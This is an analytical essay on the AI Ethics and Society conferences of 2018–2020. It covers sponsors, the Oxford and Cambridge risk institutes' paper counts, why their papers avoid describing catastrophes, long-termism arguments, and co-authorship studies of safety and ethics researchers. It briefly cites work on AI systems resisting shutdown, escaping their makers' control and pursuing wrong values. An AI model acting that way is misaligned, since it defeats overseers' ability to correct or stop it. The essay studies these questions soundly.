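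It could also produce catastrophe pathways, since each session is a step-by-step story about powerful AI. The paper prints part of one ending, set in 2035. Unemployment is 17.1 percent, a basic income keeps most people content, and several sources confirm that someone has built artificial general intelligence. The sources' confidence that it is safe ranges from 25 to 75 percent. The excerpt also mentions China's plans for a small city on Mars, but it does not include whether the system turned out to be safe.

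### Fear of machines that outrank us

Two papers by Stephen Cave, who ran LCFI, are about how people imagine powerful AI. He wrote *Scary Robots*, a poster at the 2019 conference, with Kate Coughlan of the BBC and Kanta Dihal, who was also at LCFI. They surveyed 1,078 British adults online. Those who had heard of AI rated eight statements about its future, four of which the researchers considered hopeful and four frightening.

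The statement closest to describing a catastrophe was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Forty-five percent of respondents were concerned about this and 7 percent were excited, while 30 percent thought it likely and 16 percent unlikely. Cave and colleagues call it the "Uprising" story, although it mentions no revolt or harm. More people, 51 percent, were concerned that AI would make them over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships. Sixty-two percent felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one of them wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" The results may not apply elsewhere. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) notes that much of the survey research on AI comes from Western, English-speaking countries.

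A year later, in *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) suggested where the fear of powerful machines might come from. The paper traces a long habit of using intelligence to justify power. Aristotle argued that people with superior reason should rule and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. European colonisers used much the same argument. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to prove that mental ability was inherited. American supporters of eugenics turned a French test for children who needed extra help into a way of ranking everyone, and tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. The psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank races by intelligence, but later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

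Cave argues that people raised with the idea that the clever rule the rest will naturally expect a cleverer machine to rule them. He adds that affluent white men have had the most to gain from this idea, which may be why they talk most loudly about superintelligence. If a machine became more intelligent than they are, they would have to give up either their position or the argument that their intelligence entitles them to it.

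This history might explain the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A system that pursues the wrong goal could be dangerous regardless of Aristotle's views on slavery, and the accidents that Maas describes don't require an especially intelligent machine. Cave claims only that the history makes the fear easier to understand. A simpler explanation for why affluent white men voice the fear most loudly is that they dominate most public discussion of technology, including optimistic discussion.

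If Cave is right, people with less status should be less afraid of superintelligence. The British survey comes close to testing this, but Cave and colleagues break down by gender, income and education who had heard the story about computers becoming more powerful than people, not who was worried by it. Forty-eight percent of men had heard the story, compared with 39 percent of women, and it was also better known among people with higher incomes and more education.

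## Who organised, funded and filled the early conferences

Researchers from the four institutes were a small minority at AIES. People from outside the institutes also helped run the conference, and other organisations helped pay for it. But critics of the AI safety field argue that a few rich donors largely built the field, and some of those donors' money reached AIES. The conference's programmes and calls for papers show how large a part the institutes and their supporters played.

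### The first meeting

Four programme chairs divided the 2018 conference by discipline. Francesca Rossi of IBM covered AI, Barack Obama's former chief economist Jason Furman covered jobs, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University covered law, and Huw Price covered philosophy. Price had founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and was also running LCFI. At least three of the 44 programme committee members also came from these institutes: Shahar Avin, Stephen Cave and the philosopher Anna Alexandrova.

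AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists six sponsors:

- Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on risks to civilisation
- DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit of Google's AI laboratory
- Future of Life Institute
- IBM Research AI
- PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting and consulting firm
- Tulane University in New Orleans, which hosted the opening event.

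BERI and the Future of Life Institute both express concern about catastrophe in their guide entries. BERI wants to improve civilisation's "long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". The Future of Life Institute argues that people could learn to handle fire by making mistakes, but should plan ahead for nuclear weapons and very strong AI. Tallinn had co-founded this institute as well, and he was a major donor to BERI. The sponsors' money paid for students, invited speakers and social events, and kept the registration fee down. The guide doesn't give amounts.

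The conference opened on 1 February with a public panel at Tulane, "What will Artificial Intelligence bring? Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The description on AIES's *Panels* page covers value alignment, data and bias, regulation and lost jobs, but not the superhuman intelligence in the title. Furman was on the panel with the computer scientist Peter Stone and two ethicists, Wendell Wallach and Paula Boddington. None of them belonged to the four institutes, although the Future of Life Institute had funded Boddington's research at Oxford on codes of ethics for AI, according to AIES's *Speakers* page.

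The other invited talks that year were about driverless cars, civil liberties, automation and empathy. Carol Rose, who ran the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, gave the talk on civil liberties. So the conference covered rights and justice from the start, alongside the panel on superhuman intelligence.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper on the AI race shared the best paper award with a paper on visualising what happens inside a neural network. According to ACM SIGAI's launch notice, the programme committee would choose the winner. Cave sat on that committee, and Price, one of the chairs, was his colleague at LCFI. Committees normally keep members out of decisions about their own work, and nothing in the documents suggests that this one didn't, although the connections look uncomfortably close. The paper was also in the law sessions, which Marchant chaired. The other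 chairs had similar ties to the programme, as Rossi co-wrote two of the accepted papers and Marchant co-wrote one. The conference was new and probably had to rely on people who already knew each other.

### From superhuman intelligence to racial justice

The organisers changed every year, and so did what they asked for:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opening event | Panel on superhuman intelligence | Panel on responsible AI | Lecture on computing and racial justice |
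| Topics in the call | 12 | 13 | 23 |
| "Human-level AI" listed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Topics on safety and control | "Controlling AI" | "Value alignment and AI safety"; "Meaningful human control of AI" | "Meaningful control, safety, and security of AI" |
| Some new topics | | Surveillance and manipulation | Vulnerable groups, geopolitics, environmental costs, when to ban AI |
| Approach wanted | "Scientific" | "Rigorous" | "Rigorous", with critical and ethnographic work welcome |

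Safety was, if anything, more prominent in 2019 than before. AIES added "AI safety" to the topic of value alignment and kept human-level AI on its list of topics. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, one of that year's chairs, listed OpenAI as one of her affiliations. Price had stepped down as a chair but spoke on the opening panel.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, gave the first invited talk of 2019, on how people talk about AI. According to the abstract in AIES's *Program Guide* (2019), he contrasted a global project to which every nation can contribute with a "race" that America must not lose. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had drawn much the same contrast a year earlier. Calo then applied the argument to the conference's own language, saying that talk of "ethics" and "governance" also subtly favours a smaller role for government. Most of the papers from Oxford and Cambridge used those words.

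The change was much larger in 2020. AIES added inequality and "power relations" to the concerns in the opening paragraph of its call for papers and invited people with "lived experience" of AI's effects to contribute. The new chairs were Annette Markham, who studies digital culture, the lawyer Julia Powles, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and Anne Washington, who works on data policy. None of the chairs came from the four institutes, and neither did any of the seven people on AIES's *Steering Committee* page for that year.

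Charlton McIlwain of New York University gave the public opening lecture, "Computerize the Race Problem?". According to AIES's summary, he described how civil rights activists in the 1960s tried to warn the people building early computers, who ignored them and worked with governments and industry on machines that treated the activists as the problem. The other keynote speakers talked about the limits of AI ethics, machines that judge humans, people's control over their data, and AI and development in poorer countries. None of the keynote titles mentions human-level AI or long-term risk.

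The organisers' choices did shift towards power, race and inequality, but the papers changed less. As a crude measure, 12 of the 60 papers in the 2018 programme (20 percent) had a form of "fair", "bias" or "discriminate" in their titles, compared with 18 of 69 in 2019 (26 percent) and 19 of 71 in 2020 (27 percent). Most of the rise came in 2019, before the new chairs took over.

The 2020 call no longer listed fairness as a topic. Powles may have influenced that change. She and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had argued in a 2018 essay that trying to fix bias in AI distracts people from asking whether anyone should build the system at all. Dropping fairness and adding "when, why and how to ban" AI fits that argument well, but four people wrote the call, and the change may have had a more ordinary reason.

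### How many papers came from the institutes

A paper counts as the institutes' if at least one author worked at FHI, GovAI, CSER or LCFI at the time. Looser connections, such as an unpaid fellowship, don't qualify. The count excludes student abstracts and invited talks. The last column shows how many of the institutes' papers give a catastrophe pathway.

| Year | Accepted papers | From the institutes | Share | With a catastrophe pathway |
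|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 61 | 1 | 2% | 0 |
| 2019 | 69 | 3 | 4% | 0 |
| 2020 | 71 | 9 | 13% | 0 |
| Total | 201 | 13 | 6% | 0 |

The only paper in 2018 was on the AI race. All three papers in 2019 came from LCFI: a survey about scary robots, a paper on the limits of ethical principles, and one on AI that extends people's thinking. FHI, GovAI and CSER had no papers that year.

Besides those described earlier, the nine papers in 2020 include one by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone on the division between near-term and long-term concerns, and one by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Dafoe on AI that needs less data. Six of the nine were talks, according to AIES's list of accepted papers. The institutes therefore gave about 18 percent of the talks but only about 8 percent of the posters.

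The rule matters most for 2018. It excludes Maas's paper on AI accidents, because he joined GovAI later, and Ryan Carey's paper, because he was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and moved to FHI afterwards. Counting both would raise the 2018 total to three, or 5 percent, and make the later growth look less steep.

Carey's paper also shows that people outside the institutes worried about very capable AI at AIES. He showed how a programmer's mistake could remove a system's reason to obey a command to shut down. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley co-wrote two papers on alignment, and in 2020 he and two colleagues presented a way to make AI systems avoid unnecessary side effects. These are technical papers about how a system might go wrong. It is impossible to tell from a title whether any of the 188 papers from outside the institutes describes such a failure leading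 to a catastrophe, so the zeros in the table apply only to the institutes' 13 papers.

### Who paid for the research

A researcher's funding matters more than a conference's because a grant can pay for two years of someone's work, while sponsorship might pay for a reception.

Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the best known from this circle, had money from both sides of the argument over whether to focus on long-term or present concerns about AI. One funder they acknowledge is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gives mostly on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has been the largest funder of work on AI risk. The other is the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which several foundations and technology investors started in 2017 with $27 million, mainly to support research on AI's present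 effects on society.

Zhang and Dafoe also thank Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tim Hwang, who ran the research initiative that the second fund paid for. People close to both funders had therefore commented on the work, so the funders' role could go beyond providing money. Such comments are common in policy research, and there is no sign that either man asked for a particular result.

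O'Keefe and colleagues don't name a funder in their conference paper. But all six listed GovAI as their affiliation, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy had promised about £13 million to FHI, which then included GovAI. An author whose institute is funded by such a grant may have no project funding to acknowledge. Acknowledgements are therefore a poor guide to how much philanthropic money supported these papers, and probably understate it.

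Funding in Cambridge was more mixed. LCFI's main funder, the Leverhulme Trust, is a general research charity that began with a soap manufacturer's fortune and has no particular interest in extinction. All three of the institutes' papers in 2019 came from LCFI, so their funding came from the Leverhulme Trust rather than from long-termist donors.

### The charge that donors built the field

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) wrote the fullest version of the critique, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that AI safety is founded on effective altruism, long-termism and the study of existential risk, and that overlapping groups of believers have turned these ideas into a field with large sums of money. Belfield used the idea of an epistemic community to explain why AI workers win. Ahmed and colleagues use the same idea to ask whether outsiders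 should trust what such a community claims to know.

They look at four ways the community grows: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. Donors fund both the career advice that steers talented students towards AI risk and the jobs those students then take. The new researchers produce forecasts and papers, which make the risk look better established and attract more students and donors. Some members move on to companies, universities and government, where their shared views can be mistaken for independent agreement.

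A refereed conference is not one of the four, so applying the critique to AIES takes an extra step. A critic might say that two charities that fear catastrophe helped to pay for a new conference, with a founder of CSER as one of its chairs. In this account, his colleagues won a prize there, which made their concerns respectable among academics, and within two years the institutes had nine papers on the programme.

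The documents support every event in that story, but they don't show that any event caused the next, and some of the timing doesn't fit. The institutes had their fewest papers in 2018, when their ties to the organisers were closest. They had their most in 2020, when none of them had a place among the chairs or on the steering committee and the keynotes were about race and inequality. If friendly organisers had been the reason for the papers, the number should have fallen as those ties weakened.

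BERI and the Future of Life Institute were two of the conference's six sponsors in 2018 and two of its ten in 2019, when the others included Google, Facebook, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation. The two might have given a larger share of the money than these counts suggest, since the 2019 guide sorts sponsors into gold, silver and bronze levels and its cover lists BERI first, in an order that is not alphabetical. But the technology companies had at least as much reason to want a programme favourable to them.

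Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini won the 2019 best student paper award for testing commercial software that guesses people's gender from their faces. They found that Amazon's software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Amazon, a sponsor of the conference, had publicly disputed the findings. The main award went to two researchers from Facebook, also a sponsor. Together, the two awards are decent evidence that the sponsors did not pick the winners, though a determined critic could cite the Facebook award as a sign of influence.

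Peer review is a weaker defence than it sounds, at least for 2018. The first call for papers doesn't mention hiding authors' names from reviewers. From 2019 authors had to remove their names, but reviewers could often guess them by searching for the paper's subject. Zhang and Dafoe, for instance, had put their full survey report online ten months before the deadline for the 2020 conference.

Even perfectly fair referees can only choose among the papers submitted, and can't commission a good one on, for example, the working conditions of people who label data. If donors pay twenty researchers to think about transformative AI, the conference will receive more papers on it, and honest referees will accept the better ones. This part of Ahmed and colleagues' critique fits AIES best. GovAI started in 2018, and by 2020 five of the institutes' nine papers had a GovAI author. Growth in the number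 of paid researchers explains the rise more simply than influence over the conference does.

Some of the researchers were open about building a field. Avin and colleagues begin their paper on role-play by describing the creation of "an AI strategy research community", and say they developed the game with its members, partly to spread the community's questions and findings to people in policy. Scholars of fairness in AI were also building a field in those years, with their own conferences, grants and prizes, and few people would call their results suspect for that reason. An objection to field-building in AI safety therefore has to be that the money came from too few people, or that it rewarded agreement.

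Knowing how many papers the institutes submitted would help to settle whether AIES favoured them. The conference accepted about a third of all submissions in 2020, so nine acceptances from 27 submissions would be about average. If the institutes had submitted only ten, the referees either thought unusually well of their work or judged it leniently, and someone would have to read the reviews to find out which.

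## What the papers say about catastrophe and why they say so little

None of the institutes' 13 papers describes a catastrophe step by step, although some of the people who wrote them had said elsewhere that AI might end humanity. In 2016 Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an MIT Technology Review article headlined "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Dafoe later co-wrote the survey, the openness paper and the windfall proposal for AIES, none of which uses the word "existential" in its main text.

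### Where catastrophe turns up

O'Keefe and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, much of which is about how a machine could escape its makers' control and destroy humanity. They cite it once, alongside a survey of AI researchers, to support the statement that the upper limit of AI's abilities probably lies above human abilities, which they use to argue that machines could do nearly all jobs. They also cite a chapter on superintelligent AI by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn three times, on lost jobs, the concentration of capital and rapid economic change. The word "superintelligence" appears only in their reference list.

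One phrase in their conclusion could refer to something worse. They think it would be wrong for a few companies to keep the windfall, partly because humanity "will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". They don't specify the risk. This is a familiar argument for compensation if they mean unemployment, but a much stronger one if they also mean extinction. Even at $100,000 per life, a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people comes to $8 trillion, which is more than a year's profit in their example.

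Shevlane and Dafoe mention two large disasters when they compare AI with other fields, neither of which involves AI. In their nuclear example, more publishing in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities. They also discuss research on making viruses, some of which, such as HIV, have no vaccine.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can accommodate an AI catastrophe. They write that the good and bad effects of publishing both grow with the possible harm, and they illustrate this by comparing a flaw in Facebook with a flaw in a much smaller website. In the conclusion they ask for norms that "can scale and readily adapt to more powerful AI capabilities". But they set aside military instability and don't explain what more powerful AI might do, so readers have to supply their own reason for wanting such norms.

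| Paper | Nearest thing to a catastrophe | Its part in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | A greater risk of conflict | A reason to change how people talk about AI |
| Shevlane and Dafoe | Nuclear bombs and viruses without a vaccine | Comparisons with AI |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | Mass unemployment and other suffering | A reason to share profits |
| Zhang and Dafoe | An accident that kills a tenth of humanity | One of 13 problems for people to rate |

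The two most terrible harms matter least to the arguments of the papers that mention them. The case for caution about publishing AI research would be almost as strong without the bombs, and the survey would have 12 problems instead of 13 without the mass deaths. The race paper and the windfall proposal do depend on their harms, but neither needs to define them precisely. A conflict would be a good reason to avoid talk of a race whether it killed thousands or billions.

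### What Dafoe wrote in 2018

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which FHI published in August 2018, is much more direct. He describes the problem as finding the global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the good development and use of advanced AI. He also outlines four ways in which it could go catastrophically wrong:

- Lasting totalitarianism. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could let a few leaders hold power without much help from anyone else.
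- War between great powers. AI could make a first strike tempting, or speed up a crisis until people can't manage it.
- Superhuman systems with the wrong values. These could cause extinction, and Dafoe thinks the danger is greater if laboratories and countries are racing.
- The erosion of values. Competition could force everyone to keep giving up things they care about in order not to fall behind.

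These outlines are a few sentences each, so even the agenda does not describe a complete pathway. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, praise the agenda for stating openly that it focuses on extreme risks, but think Dafoe could have explained more fully why he chose that focus.

The subjects of the AIES papers nearly all have a place in the agenda, though the dates don't allow a simple story in which Dafoe wrote a plan and everyone carried it out:

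- The AI race. A race that sacrifices safety is on Dafoe's list of risks. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh dated their paper nine months before the agenda and worked at other institutes.
- The windfall. Job losses and inequality are on the list too. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the agenda in a footnote, among other works on machines that replace workers.
- Public opinion. Dafoe counts the public among the groups whose politics will shape AI. The survey's interviews had finished two months before the agenda came out.
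- Publication. This has the loosest connection. It isn't on the summary list of risks, but it fits the search for better norms.

The agenda is more useful for showing why Dafoe thought these subjects were worth studying. He lists job losses alongside totalitarianism and strategic instability, so it is clear why someone concerned about extreme risks would study them. The windfall paper mentions job losses without those other risks.

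### Four distinctions inside two words

People often explain the difference between Dafoe's agenda and ordinary AI ethics by calling one "long-term" and the other "near-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worked at FHI and LCFI, presented their paper at the 2020 meeting to argue that these two words mix up four separate choices:

- Capabilities. Does the research deal with today's AI or with much more advanced systems?
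- Impacts. Does it deal with immediate effects or with effects far in the future?
- Certainty. Are the problems well understood or speculative?
- Extremity. Does it cover harms of every size or mainly the very large ones?

Writers switch between meanings of "near-term" and "long-term" without noticing. In a 2017 guide to AI policy careers, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by when they arise, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues mostly by how advanced AI must be to raise them. The lasting effects of today's systems fit neither definition well. For instance, an algorithm already in use might create irreversible inequalities or permanently change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly work on questions like these because they think other researchers have neglected them.

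Prunkl and Whittlestone also blame the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for arguments in which people miss each other's point. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon and so did not see it as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying does not require superintelligence to be close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet, which a better survey of arrival dates would not have settled.

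Here is a rough placing of the four main papers on the same four scales:

| Subject | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race talk | Current to very advanced | Immediate and later | The talk is certain, the race less so | Large |
| Publishing research | Current, with stronger AI in mind | Mostly immediate | Fairly well understood | Mostly moderate |
| Windfall | Transformative | Decades away | Speculative | Large |
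| Public opinion | Mixed | Within ten years | Mixed | From unfair hiring to mass death |

Only the windfall proposal is long-term in every column, and it is about money. The survey includes by far the worst event, but Zhang and Dafoe asked about the next ten years. The label "the long-term papers" therefore describes the institutes more than the papers' contents.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone list the effects of transformative AI on "race dynamics and power relations" among the subjects that people call long-term. By "race" they mean the race to build such AI. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* changed the phrase to "race relations, and power dynamics". This was probably just a slip, but it turned a phrase about competition between states into one about racism, and the sentence still made sense. Two groups of researchers can agree on wording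 this broad while having different things in mind.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had approached the same division differently in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. They kept the two terms but called the split between the camps a mistake and asked for more attention to what connects them.

An example shows how joining the concerns could help. Suppose a government sets up an office to investigate accidents with medical AI. Its staff learn to analyze failed systems, and the law lets them demand records from companies. If far more dangerous systems arrive ten years later, the government will already have investigators, legal powers and companies that are used to reporting. People who think about those later systems can also help the office now, perhaps by spotting a rule that will stop working once doctors can no longer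 check the machine's answers.

The office would be much less useful if the disaster came without smaller accidents beforehand, or if a foreign army caused it. So how much the two concerns have in common depends on how the catastrophe would happen, and the AIES papers leave that out.

### Did they tone it down for the audience?

The least flattering explanation is that the researchers feared extinction but wrote about jobs and conflict because an ethics conference would take those more seriously. If so, we would expect them to have been more open among people who shared their worries, and the conference to have been a hard place to discuss extinction. We would also expect their wording to have become more careful in 2020, when the organisers were more interested in power and inequality.

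They were more open elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2019) published the slides of a talk in which Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed a future race to AGI. He asked whether it would leave "room for many winners" and whether the leader might become unassailable. His ideal was a safe and globally cooperative project whose benefits everyone expected to share. His list of what people could do now began with "Rhetoric", the subject of his AIES paper. The talk presented this as an early step towards managing AGI, whereas the AIES abstract presented it as a proposal about public language. O'Keefe similarly kept his long-termist argument for the Windfall Clause to a forum post.

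The other two predictions fit the evidence poorly. According to AIES's *Preliminary Program* (2018), the first conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence, and Carey's paper, about systems that might resist a shutdown, was accepted as a talk. Prunkl and Whittlestone's 2020 paper, which refers repeatedly to "existential" threats and risks, was also accepted as a talk. The only mention of AI killing a tenth of humanity also comes from 2020, when the explanation predicts the most caution.

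Dafoe wasn't hiding anything either, since his agenda and his reply to Etzioni were both public. The remaining explanation is that researchers adjusted their writing to their audience, as economists do when they write for a newspaper rather than a journal. That may explain why O'Keefe dropped a paragraph, but not why five other people joined him in working on corporate donations.

Some of the writers may have had little to tone down. Cave argued in 2020 that treating intelligence as a right to dominate encourages fears of superintelligence, so he probably wasn't secretly trying to spread those fears.

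Abel's notes on the 2018 talk suggest another reason for saying little about catastrophe, the worry that discussing AI's power could be an information hazard. Someone with that worry would avoid describing how AI could cause a catastrophe, even to the most sympathetic audience. This explanation fits the race paper better than the others, although Ó hÉigeartaigh evidently didn't think the hazard ruled out showing public slides about unassailable leadership.

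### Governance for an unknown danger

Perhaps the researchers left out pathways to catastrophe because they did not know which was right and thought better institutions would help in any case. If so, they would probably have disagreed about how the catastrophe would happen and chosen measures that work against several kinds of catastrophe.

Prunkl and Whittlestone observed that even people who prioritised advanced AI differed substantially on why its risks mattered most and what to do about them. Dafoe's four outlines have little in common except that they involve AI. Some staff would have left a research centre that insisted on one pathway.

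Whether the measures really work for all four is another matter:

- Less racing would help against war, unsafe superhuman systems and the erosion of values, because competition makes all three worse. It might do nothing about totalitarianism. Two governments could get along very well while each used AI to watch its own citizens.
- Holding back dangerous research makes misuse harder, but it also leaves the knowledge with a few companies and states, which could make totalitarianism easier.
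- A Windfall Clause would spread some of the money, and therefore some of the power. It can't help if the system that earns the profits also kills the beneficiaries.
- A survey protects nobody directly. It can tell policymakers which measures the public would accept.

The explanation fits the race paper well and the others less well. It also implies that researchers who thought a measure useful against several dangers would say so, since that would strengthen their case, but the papers mostly don't. Shevlane and Dafoe come close when they ask for norms that can cope with stronger AI. O'Keefe and colleagues list four motives for the Clause, but they don't mention that it might help against several kinds of catastrophe.

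### Lawyers and political scientists

The simplest explanation is that people wrote about what they knew, in the space they had. Shevlane worked in Oxford's law faculty, Dafoe in its politics department, and O'Keefe had trained as a lawyer. People with these backgrounds who want to help with AI will probably choose problems from their own fields, such as drafting contracts or studying what voters think.

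In the openness paper, Shevlane and Dafoe took both their question and much of their answer from their own field. Scholars of international relations had long asked whether a weapon such as the machine gun makes attack easier than defence, and Shevlane and Dafoe applied that question to a piece of knowledge. They also drew on a study by the political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel of when a government should publish information that could help terrorists, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants.

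It works less well for the race paper, because Ó hÉigeartaigh did his doctorate on genomes and Cave is a philosopher, though philosophers are at least used to thinking carefully about language.

The papers say little about catastrophe much more because of their disciplines than because of the page limit. A path to catastrophe can be described in four or five sentences, and Carey described a failure step by step in the same six pages. Shevlane and Dafoe had room for one in their appendix on accidents, but their examples there include a leak from a careless biology laboratory, YouTube recommendations and offensive machine-written text. The full report on the Windfall Clause is many times longer than the conference paper and is still about law and money.

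The survey is the exception, because its seven pages had no room for the longer report's chapter on extinction. Even for that chapter, respondents gave their opinions on the outcome without reading about how a disaster might happen.

On this evidence, the researchers' training best explains which subjects they chose. Uncertainty about how AI might cause a catastrophe helps explain why people who feared extinction thought those subjects were worth several years of work. The researchers seem to have toned down a few paragraphs. Grant applications would be the best way to check, because researchers have to tell a funder what the work is for. If the application for a project is about preventing extinction and the resulting paper is only about inequality, the researchers toned down their work more than the published documents suggest.

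### What a missing pathway costs

Nobody can do much to test the claim that rivalry over AI makes a catastrophe more likely, because it doesn't say what should happen first. A pathway does. Take the case of two nuclear powers that put AI into their missile-warning systems, with some invented probabilities:

- They both install such systems: 50 percent.
- At least one of them cuts testing to keep up: 40 percent.
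- The badly tested system reports an attack that isn't happening: 10 percent.
- The officers believe it and fire: 5 percent.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 percent, or one chance in a thousand. A critic who thinks only one crew in a thousand would fire gets 0.002 percent, which is 50 times lower. The two now know they disagree about how officers would act, and they can look at real false alarms, such as the one in 1983 that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged to be a mistake. They can also check over the next few years whether anyone is cutting the tests.

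A reasonable reply is that a catastrophe could happen in many ways, so refuting one of them does not show that the world is safe. If there were 20 independent pathways, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the total risk would be about 2 percent, and ruling one out would only lower it to about 1.9 percent. Detailed stories can also lead people to overestimate a risk. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, although adding details can never make a story more likely.

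Both points are good reasons not to rely on a single scenario, but they don't justify leaving scenarios out altogether. With one more paragraph, the race paper could have described one pathway as an example and warned that there were others.

Leaving out how a harm would unfold can also lead to bad advice. Shevlane and Dafoe treat a greater harm as a larger version of a smaller one. Suppose that publishing a method leads to one attack, after which defenders learn how to stop the next ten. If the attacks are fake product reviews, publishing does much more good than harm. If the first attack is an engineered virus that kills a billion people, the lesson comes too late to help much, and the researcher should not have published. The framework can handle this case, but only if its user thinks about how the harm would unfold instead of simply multiplying a smaller one.

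Leaving out the long-term motive can also make readers suspicious. A trade union official might support the Windfall Clause because it would help people who lose their jobs, and later come across Dafoe's agenda or O'Keefe's forum post. The Clause would still help the union's members just as much, but the official could reasonably wonder whether workers were ever the main reason for it, and what would happen to them if the researchers' two aims conflicted. A sentence in the original paper about the long-term motive would have prevented this, but it would have put off some readers at the start.

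### Agreeing without settling the argument about the future

The main advantage of a governance framing is that people can support the same measure for different reasons. How much this helps depends on how deeply they disagree, and they disagree quite deeply about long-termism.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a research project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it saves eight lives on average. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, it saves another 100,000. A health programme that is certain to save 1,000 people therefore saves more lives than the project if only people alive now count, but far fewer if future people count too.

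The best argument against long-termism, which even people who value future lives can accept, is that nobody can tell whether a research project lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion, raises it by as much, or does nothing. If the number of future people is large enough, a guess of that kind outweighs any measured benefit. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng raised a related doubt about whether the work could be productive, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, though that comparison is harder to make now.

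Critics also object to who makes the guess. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, called fears about superintelligence a distraction from AI's real problems, which fall mainly on people with little say in what researchers study. Some of this criticism comes from within the field. Luke Kemp of CSER, who co-wrote the AIES paper on centralised governance, and Carla Zoe Cremer argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a narrow set of moral beliefs dominated the study of existential risk, and that a field with such ambitions for humanity should be more representative of it.

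Defenders can answer that the case holds without counting future people if the risk is high enough. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 people now alive, on average, which beats the health programme. They can add that refusing to act on risks nobody can measure would mean ignoring every danger that has no precedent, including nuclear war between superpowers. And people who are not yet born can't vote, sue or protest, so somebody else has to speak for them.

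The probability matters far more if future people are left out, because a one-in-a-million chance justifies the project on present lives alone and a one-in-a-billion chance does not. It is hard to argue for the higher figure without describing how the catastrophe would happen and how the project would prevent it. A defender who counts only present lives therefore needs such a description more than a strict long-termist does.

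The two sides don't have to settle any of this before supporting the office that investigates accidents with medical AI. The critic wants it to protect patients and the defender wants it to find warning signs, but they can agree on its powers, its staff and its independence from companies. They will disagree when it can afford only ten investigations a year and has a hundred accidents to choose from. The critic will want to investigate the accidents that hurt the most people, and the defender will want those that reveal the most about stronger systems, so they will have to discuss the future to decide.

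## Whether the safety and ethics communities came closer together

People who fear catastrophe and people who care mainly about present harm could both support an office that investigates AI accidents, but researchers from the two groups may not work together in practice. Three studies published since December 2025 have counted papers to find out whether they do. In these studies, "AI safety" roughly means research on keeping capable systems under control, and "AI ethics" means research on fairness, accountability and harm to people now. All three find that the fields are largely separate, but their most striking figures exaggerate the separation.

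### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including AIES and the larger ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, and that a language model then judged relevant.

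Each paper's score is the share of its matching terms that come from the safety list. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. About 45 percent of the papers have only safety terms (a score of 1), 46 percent have only ethics terms (a score of 0), and 9 percent have both. Each author is scored the same way across all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They ran three main tests:

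- Homophily, the share of links that join authors on the same side. It was 83.1 percent.
- Reachability. A chain of at most five links connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author. When the researchers dealt out the labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent.
- Concentration. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, sat on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the two sides. The top 5 percent sat on 88.1 percent.

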